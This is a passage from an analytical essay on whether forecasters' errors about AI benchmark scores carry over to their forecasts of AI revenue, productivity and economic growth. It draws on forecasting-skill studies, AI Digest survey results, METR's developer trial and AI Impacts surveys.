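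Spending on AI can also raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. Karger and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that five large technology companies spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of US GDP. If that spending rose by half in a year, the increase would equal about 0.75% of GDP, before subtracting imported equipment and spending abroad. That is nearly as much as economists expected rapid AI progress to add to growth. Fast growth in 2026 could therefore result from investment that forecasters underpredicted, in which case it would not be evidence of how sensitive the economy is to AI capabilities.

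Labor productivity is somewhat more informative because it removes the effect of changes in total hours worked, but it still rises when companies give workers more equipment. Total factor productivity removes that effect too, but it can look weak at first, while companies spend time and money reorganizing and retraining staff. Weak productivity in 2026 therefore wouldn't rule out large gains later.

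Labor force participation had fallen to 62% by February 2026, more than a third of the way to the economists' forecast of 61.0% for 2030. The economists had expected ageing to push it down even if AI progressed slowly, so we can learn little about AI from the fall.

To separate errors about AI capability from errors about its effect on growth, an analyst needs to know both how capable AI became and how much the economy grew. If AI reaches the rapid scenario and growth is still 2.5%, the forecasters were wrong about AI capability, and even their low estimate of its effect on growth was too high unless something else held growth back. If AI reaches that scenario and growth is 8%, most of the error came from underestimating the effect. If AI progresses slowly, the analyst would learn little about how the economy responds to highly capable AI.

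The survey's short-run questions will provide an earlier check. Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts for US GDP growth and labor productivity growth from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026. They also forecast the annual recurring revenue of the highest-earning AI company at the end of 2026. All three questions should resolve by spring 2027, which would give the same people's errors on AI revenue and national growth for the same year. None of the three questions is about a benchmark, though. Respondents to the revenue question also saw a starting figure of $10 billion, for OpenAI in June 2025, which was far below what Anthropic was earning a year later.

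## Whether the same individuals err on both kinds of question

Panel medians can't show whether the same people make both kinds of error. If underprediction is a personal trait, the people with the lowest benchmark forecasts should also have the lowest economic forecasts. Psychologists have studied for more than a decade whether people who forecast well on one set of questions also do well on another, and have found that they mostly do. But those studies measured the size of people's errors, not whether their forecasts were too high or too low.

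### Is forecasting skill general?

Much of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the most successful research team in the IARPA tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 questions over two years. IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt. Participants tried 121 questions on average and could pick the easier ones, so the researchers standardized the Brier scores within each question to show how each person did relative to others who answered it.

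The standardized scores had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which means roughly that if the same people answered a second, similar set of questions, their average scores on the two sets would correlate at about 0.88. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 most accurate and 100 least accurate people. The two groups still differed by more than half a standard deviation on the remaining questions.

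Mellers and colleagues grouped the questions by answer format, region of the world and length. People who were accurate in one group tended to be accurate in the others, and a single factor captured much of the variation in accuracy. But none of these groupings separates economic questions from the rest, so the analysis doesn't show whether people who forecast debt ratings well also forecast weapons tests well.

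Other studies found weaker but clear consistency. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between people's performance in one year of the tournament and the next. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied 326 volunteers who answered geopolitical questions in a later IARPA competition. They split the 188 questions into two halves by resolution date and scored accuracy in three ways. For each measure, the correlation between people's scores on the two halves was between 0.36 and 0.40. These correlations may be lower than 0.65 largely because of noise, since the average participant answered only 14 questions.

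Researchers have also tried to identify good forecasters without waiting for a long track record. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a paper from a team led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about a wide variety of events, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The test combines real forecasting questions with cognitive tasks, such as updating a probability on new evidence. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. A superforecaster's article about an earlier version, also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* and published by Telling the Future, reports that the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% of the variance and that the test was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

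### Accuracy without direction

Forecasters' skill can carry over perfectly from one subject to another even when the direction of their errors does not. Suppose Eva's forecasts are 0.3 too low on benchmarks and 0.3 too high on economic questions, while Finn's are 0.9 too low and 0.9 too high. Eva is more accurate on both, so a study of accuracy would find that skill carries over. But their signed errors are negatively correlated, because Finn is further below the truth on benchmarks and further above it on economic questions. Knowing that Finn was too low on benchmarks would therefore be a reason to lower his economic forecasts.

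People chosen for their accuracy can still share a bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews contests in which the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. All of these forecasts were about benchmarks, so they don't show whether the same people's economic forecasts were also too low.

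Recoding the data from the older tournaments could provide some evidence about the direction of individuals' errors. Of the 199 questions that Mellers and colleagues used, 150 had only two possible answers, and for many of these, one answer meant that things would stay as they were. An analyst could calculate how much more probability each person gave to change than their peers did, separately for economic and other questions. A strong correlation between the two would suggest that some people generally expect more change than others do, but it wouldn't show that this tendency extends to AI.

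### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about both the near future and the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute correlated their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

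Comparing forecasters' accuracy with their risk estimates doesn't test whether benchmark errors predict economic errors. The risk estimates can't be scored yet because the outcomes aren't known, and an estimate of the chance of extinction isn't a forecast of growth. The accuracy scores also combine subjects. Caution tended to reduce accuracy on AI benchmarks and increase it on climate technology. These effects would partly cancel in the overall scores, so accuracy could be unrelated to long-run beliefs even if each forecaster leaned the same way on every subject.

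In the tournament's published paper, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not especially extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look harder for evidence confirming their beliefs when they don't expect to be embarrassed by the results soon. If so, someone's short-range benchmark forecasts may reveal little about their forecasts for the economy in 2050. But the finding concerns beliefs about danger, and someone can expect a catastrophe without expecting unusual economic growth beforehand.

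Some evidence suggests that people have personal tendencies that cross subjects. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated. He gave as one possible reason that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. The correlation is between forecasts rather than accuracy scores, so it concerns the direction in which people's forecasts lean. But it may have little to do with the pace of technology, since someone who thinks the world is fragile could expect AI to improve quickly or slowly.

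Karger also described a later project with 22 people, some very concerned about AI and others sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Yet both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by then AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, but the short-term question that did most to narrow the gap of about 25 percentage points was expected to close only about one point of it. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed about risk, so they aren't typical forecasters, but their answers show that people can make similar forecasts of what AI will be able to do and very different forecasts of its consequences.

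### Respondents with early and late timelines

The AI Digest survey about 2025 asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is partly an economic question because it depends on cost. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected this by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, for example on FrontierMath, than those who expected it later.

This result would make sense if some people simply believe in faster change than others. It could have been different, because people can disagree about what benchmarks mean, as Lifland and Erdil do. Epoch AI does not report how large the difference between the two groups was across all the benchmarks, or whether they also differed on revenue.

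The groups were about equally accurate on the benchmarks. In the survey's scoring, where a higher score is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group +0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). One group could still have consistently expected more progress than the other. The median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench, so expecting more progress than other respondents would have lowered a forecaster's score on the first and raised it on the second.

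### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Cotra, who now works at METR, is the clearest individual case because she published her scored forecasts. She registered them in the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024 and reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence a year later. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced o3's much higher score about a week after she answered. But she underestimated AI companies' annualized revenue. She expected it to reach about $17 billion, and it reached about $30.5 billion, a log-ratio error of +0.58.

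Part of that error came from her baseline. She remembered using a baseline of roughly $4.5 billion, and her forecast was 3.8 times that. If she had multiplied the corrected baseline of $6.4 billion by the same factor, she would have forecast about $24 billion, and her error would have fallen to +0.23.

Cotra's case shows that someone can underestimate revenue without underestimating benchmarks. But the forecaster-level test compares people with their peers, so her opposite errors aren't evidence against a personal trait. The median respondent expected $16 billion in revenue, and Cotra's forecast was slightly higher. She was probably also more bullish than the median on several benchmarks, because her forecasts were mostly above the outcomes and the median forecasts were mostly below them. She therefore seems to have leaned the same way on both kinds of question, relative to her peers. Her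 errors had opposite signs because the whole group's revenue forecasts were much too low.

Even this is only weak evidence of a trait. Her revenue forecast was just 6% above the median, while her forecasts on at least some benchmarks were well above it. She ranked third for accuracy among the 421 respondents, which shows that a high rank can hide errors in opposite directions. Her rank is also weak evidence of skill, because the survey had only ten scored questions, and Telling the Future estimates that it takes about 100 to tell consistently good forecasters from lucky ones.

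Cotra's errors also don't look stable from year to year. She felt that before 2025 she had underestimated benchmarks and overestimated how useful AI would be, though she had no clear record to check. She forecast that METR's time horizon at 50% success would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within about two months she had decided this was much too low, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She also reconsidered her prediction that AI would probably not write a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal that year in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), although she found the case less clear than she had first thought.

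Her 2026 revenue forecast shows another difficulty in inferring a trait from one number. She forecast $110 billion and called this a roughly fivefold increase, but it is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. An analyst who relied on the $110 billion alone might conclude that she expected growth to slow, but her explanation suggests that she expected it to continue at about the same rate.

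Todd, like Cotra, seems to have been more bullish than his peers on both benchmarks and revenue. But people who publish detailed forecasts about AI are an unusual group, and two of them can't show whether the pattern holds for forecasters in general.

### The missing correlation

The published analyses of these panels do not include a correlation between individuals' benchmark errors and their economic errors, although someone may have calculated one elsewhere. The closest result for national growth comes from the 2026 survey, in which economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely also expected slightly faster growth. That pattern could result from a personal trait that affects both forecasts or from consistent reasoning from AI progress to growth.

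The AI Digest survey would support a more direct calculation. Of its 421 respondents, 380 answered the question about RE-Bench and 317 answered the one about revenue, so at least 276 answered both. The calculation requires the individual forecasts, because the scores on the survey's public leaderboard measure accuracy. Anyone with those forecasts could do the following.

1. Calculate each person's signed errors, using log odds for the four percentage scores, a simple difference for RE-Bench and a log ratio for revenue.
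2. On each question, subtract the median error of people who answered in the same period, before or after the announcement of o3. Otherwise the result would partly reflect who had seen the new scores.
3. Divide by the spread of errors on that question, and average each person's benchmark results.
4. Rank people by this average and by their revenue error, and correlate the two rankings.

With 276 people, the standard error of this correlation would be about 0.06, so even a correlation of 0.2 would be distinguishable from zero. Noise would make the observed figure too small, however:

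observed correlation = true correlation × √(benchmark reliability × revenue reliability),

where reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't noise. The five benchmark questions would help an analyst estimate the first reliability. With only one revenue question, the second would have to be a guess.

Comparing this result with the correlations between errors on different benchmarks would also help. If people's errors on one benchmark strongly predict their errors on another but barely predict their revenue errors, most of the individual tendency to err is specific to benchmarks. The question about public concern could be a further check. If people with high benchmark forecasts also expected far more Americans to worry about technology, they may simply expect large changes in everything.

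The AI Futures Project and the AI Digest asked about both benchmarks and revenue again in their 2026 survey, though respondents could skip any question. For people who took both surveys, an analyst could check whether underestimating benchmark results in the first predicts underestimating revenue in the second. This would help distinguish a lasting tendency from a temporary opinion, which matters if many people's views change as quickly as Cotra's did.

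## Why errors on the two kinds of question can differ

Calculating the correlation between people's benchmark errors and their revenue errors would not show what caused the errors, and the cause determines which other forecasts need correcting. The possible causes would produce different patterns of error, so the existing results can help distinguish between them.

### Causes that could affect both kinds of forecast

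#### Staying too close to the present value

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

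Suppose the present value is A, the outcome is Y, and a forecaster foresees only a share k of the change. Her signed error is then

error = (1 − k)(Y − A).

If k is 0.75 and revenue grows by a factor of 4.75, as it did in 2025, her log-ratio error is 0.25 × ln 4.75, or +0.39. If GDP growth rises from 2.4% to 2.8%, her error is 0.1 percentage points. So anchoring should produce large errors on anything that changes quickly, whether a score or a dollar amount, and small errors on GDP growth unless the growth rate changes a lot.

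The evidence that forecasters anchor on current values is mixed. In the AI Digest survey, FrontierMath forecasts rose sharply once respondents saw o3's score. This is consistent with anchoring, though an unbiased forecaster would also have responded to that news. However, participants in the 2022 tournament expected carbon capture to grow far more than it did, and the Metaculus crowd expected Alphabet's value to rise, but it fell. Anchored forecasts would have been closer to the starting value in both cases.

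Anchoring is also easy to confuse with an outdated starting value. In the eighth LEAP wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026, the median expert expected METR's time horizon to double about every seven months, so the experts were not assuming that it would stay near its present value. If they had started from the figure METR published before the survey closed, the same proportional growth would have given a forecast of about seven hours instead of 3.4.

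#### Underestimating exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially, and most of them guessed far too low. One way to make this mistake is to add the same amount each year instead of multiplying by the same factor. If a quantity has just gone from 10 to 30 in a year, a forecaster who adds 20 a year predicts 50 and then 70. If the quantity instead keeps tripling, it reaches 90 and then 270, so the log-ratio error is +0.59 after one year and +1.35 after two.

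Ignoring compounding barely affects a GDP forecast. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year is 13.1% larger after five years, and someone who ignored compounding would say 12.5%. The bias should therefore cause negligible errors on the size of the economy, but large errors on revenue and computing that grow with the length of the forecast.

Linear thinking about exponential growth explains less of the record than one might expect. The Metaculus crowd's underprediction of benchmarks disappeared at a two-year horizon, where linear thinking should have caused the largest errors. Many AI Digest respondents did reason exponentially about revenue, doubling or tripling it each year, but they chose too low a multiple.

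Choosing too low a rate is a separate mistake. Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the faster new one, and he says he also gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration. He had corrected how he handled the trends by the end of 2025, and says his later forecasts were more accurate. If that is typical, forecasters can unlearn part of the benchmark bias, and continuing to correct for that part after they have unlearned it would make their forecasts too high.

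#### Missing a shared driver

Forecasters can also be wrong about both kinds of question without any psychological bias. More investment buys more computing, which developers can use to train better models and serve more customers. Forecasters who underestimate investment will probably also underestimate benchmark scores and company revenue. They may underestimate GDP growth too, since the investment itself counts towards GDP. Of the three shared causes, only this one could quickly produce positive errors in every layer of the economy.

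The 2022 tournament fits this explanation, since participants underestimated spending on training runs as well as benchmark scores. The AI Digest survey fits it poorly, because an investment surprise large enough to double revenue should also have raised benchmark scores well above their forecasts, but most scores were close to them.

An error of this kind would reverse if investors withdrew. Forecasters who had learned to raise all their AI forecasts would then be too high on all of them. LEAP could test this explanation because its members have forecast investment as well as benchmark scores. If investment drives both benchmark scores and economic outcomes, forecasters who were nearly right about investment should have made smaller errors on both.

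### Why benchmark scores are hard to forecast

Researchers usually write a new benchmark so that existing AI systems fail most of it, because a benchmark that every system passes can't show which is best. This leaves a lot of room for improvement, and developers then work to raise their scores, whereas nobody tunes a model to raise national labor productivity. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise the score on it.

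The tasks also suit AI systems better than most work does. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's machine learning problems give quick feedback and have little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A forecaster who judges AI by how useful it seems at work could easily underestimate scores on such a test without making the same error about the economy.

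#### A small timing error on a steep curve

Scores on many benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve. They rise slowly at first, then steeply, and flatten as few unsolved problems remain. A logistic curve describes this pattern:

s(t) = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where s is the percentage score, m is the date when it reaches 50%, and k is the yearly rise in log odds. Suppose k is 2, and a forecaster knows the shape of the curve exactly but expects everything to happen half a year later than it does. Her error in log odds is always +1. Her error in percentage points depends on which part of the curve the deadline happens to fall in.

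| Forecast score | Actual score | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 |
| 97% | 98.9% | 1.9 |

The same forecaster's errors look large in the middle of a benchmark's score curve and very small near the top, so comparing her errors in percentage points with her errors on revenue would be misleading.

Revenue forecasts are also sensitive to timing. At the 2025 growth rate, companies that reached each level of revenue six months early would earn about 2.2 times the forecast. The same error would hardly affect a forecast of national growth, which is not currently rising nearly as steeply.

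The ceiling can also lead forecasters to overestimate scores. Epoch AI reports that some AI Digest respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly because they had reached the steep part of the curve. For the median forecast of 88% to be right, a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all the models Epoch AI has tested have solved between them. On RE-Bench, a few people forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on its seven tasks. Of the survey's four percentage scores, the median respondent overestimated only SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but four tests is a very small sample.

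Steepness can't explain the largest benchmark errors, because the experts were wrong about the timing by years. If the log odds of the best FrontierMath score rose steadily during 2026, the score passed 75% in about May, more than four years before the date for which the median LEAP expert had forecast it.

### From capability to useful work

AI can affect an economy only after people start using it, and the need to buy tools, retrain staff and reorganize work can delay that. Forecasters who are right about capabilities will still overestimate the economic effect if they overlook these delays, or underestimate it if they exaggerate them.

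So far, AI use has spread somewhat faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters thought AI would assist 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, a log-ratio error of +0.35. But a worker can use AI for a task without producing more, and forecasts of AI's effect on productivity have been too high.

#### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR that tested such forecasts directly. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. They also described the experiment to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, who forecast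 the effect and could earn $50 or more for an accurate answer.

| Group | Forecast change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers themselves | 24% less |
| **Actual result** | **19% more** |

The economists' log-ratio error was −0.67, about as large as the AI Digest respondents' error on revenue but with the opposite sign. Because the trial used existing tools, the experts didn't need to foresee any progress in AI. Their whole error came from misjudging how much those tools would help people at work. The machine learning experts gave almost the same answer as the economists, so knowing about machine learning didn't help.

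Becker and colleagues found evidence for several reasons why AI slowed the programmers down. The programmers already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also too optimistic about the tools, and still believed after the trial that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Although they misjudged AI's effect, their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take were fairly good, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

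The trial is small, its setting is unusual, and its 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The effect may also have changed quickly. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero, but both probably understate the benefit. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing.

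In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed programmers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The experts' forecasts may therefore turn out to have been premature. A saving of 39% was far off in early 2025 but could be about right for some programmers using later tools.

Surveys are a poor substitute for a trial in measuring AI's effect on productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew that perceived and measured effects differ, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Panelists who base their productivity forecasts on how much faster they feel may well repeat the experts' mistake.

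#### More code, but few more finished programs

Saving time on one task doesn't guarantee more output, because other tasks may hold the work up. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code. They compared people who had started using AI tools with similar programmers in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

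| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink as the work gets closer to a finished product. People still have to review changes and decide what to release, and AI has sped up those stages less. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human review.

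A simplified version of their model shows how strong the limit is. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human review, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity). With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If review stays at 1, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by ten raises output by about 26%, and no amount of code raises output by more than 26%. A forecaster who expected AI to double the amount of code when it actually multiplied it by ten would have a log-ratio error of +1.61 on code but only +0.04 on finished software.

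Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. It is also observational, which makes it weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

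These bottlenecks may help explain how AI companies' revenue can greatly exceed forecasts while productivity falls short of them. Revenue measures spending on AI, and programmers pay to write code with it whether or not they release more software. The bottlenecks could also ease if agents learn to review code reliably. Human effort would then matter less at that stage, and forecasters who had learned to expect small effects would underestimate them.

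### AI is still a small part of the economy

Even a very large error in forecasting AI revenue is very small relative to GDP. Fortune, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. US GDP is roughly $7.5 trillion a quarter, so Anthropic's revenue equalled about 0.23% of it.

Suppose a forecaster had expected only $8.5 billion. Revenue was double her forecast, a log-ratio error of +0.69. If all of the missing $8.5 billion were extra output in the United States, GDP would be higher than she expected by

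8.5 ÷ 7,500 = 0.11%.

Her forecast of the year's growth would be about 0.1 percentage points too low. The median economist's 80% range for average growth to 2030 was three percentage points wide, so nobody could detect an error that small in the growth figures.

The true effect could be smaller, because when a bank pays Anthropic and sells no more of its own services, Anthropic's contribution to GDP rises but the bank's falls. It could also be larger, because customers may gain more than they pay. If each dollar of revenue came with three dollars of extra output, the forecaster's growth error would still be modest, at about 0.3 points.

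This protection for growth forecasts will disappear if AI becomes a large enough part of the economy. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold, it alone would equal 2.3% of GDP, and a forecast of half that revenue would be too low by more than 1% of GDP. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how sharply AI's effect on growth could increase. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and the economy grows by 15% a year.

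Benchmark scores and economic growth could therefore be hard to forecast at different times. Misjudging AI capability causes large errors in forecasts of a test score while the score is in the middle range, where it rises steeply with capability, and smaller errors as the score nears the ceiling. The same misjudgment barely affects growth forecasts while AI does little of the economy's work, but could cause very large errors later. A panel's errors on growth may be small now only because growth hasn't yet reached the stage, if there is one, where it rises steeply with capability.

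Forecasters may also connect AI's abilities to jobs more readily than to growth. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The strength of this link was very similar in the two groups, so an error about capability would carry over to their unemployment forecasts in much the same way. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects, but Karger and colleagues asked about growth and participation, whereas a question about one's own job is already partly about employment.

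### Asking about tasks or about jobs

Wording can also make forecasts of capability and forecasts of work disagree. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports answers from the newest edition, in 2024. The surveys ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when it will be possible to automate every occupation. The two dates should be almost the same, because occupations consist of tasks and both questions are about what is feasible, not what companies will have adopted.

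AI researchers have predicted that full automation of labor will come decades after AI can do all tasks. In the 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they gave full automation of labor a 50% chance of happening within 122 years. The gap between the two forecasts remained in the next two editions of the survey.

| Edition | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that every occupation is automatable | Gap |
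|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Slow adoption can't explain the gap between the two answers, because both questions are about feasibility. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs that seem hard to automate, while "every task" does not. If the date forecast for tasks in 2023 turned out to be right, the date for occupations would be 69 years too late, even though the researchers would have made no mistake about how fast AI improves.

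Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The two kinds of forecast can therefore move in the same direction after the same news and still remain far apart.

A headline date can hide the difference between experts' answers to the two wordings. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines those answers, and the resulting median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. An analyst who compared a benchmark forecast with the answers to only one wording could reach quite different conclusions about whether the same experts underestimate AI's economic effects, depending on which wording they used.
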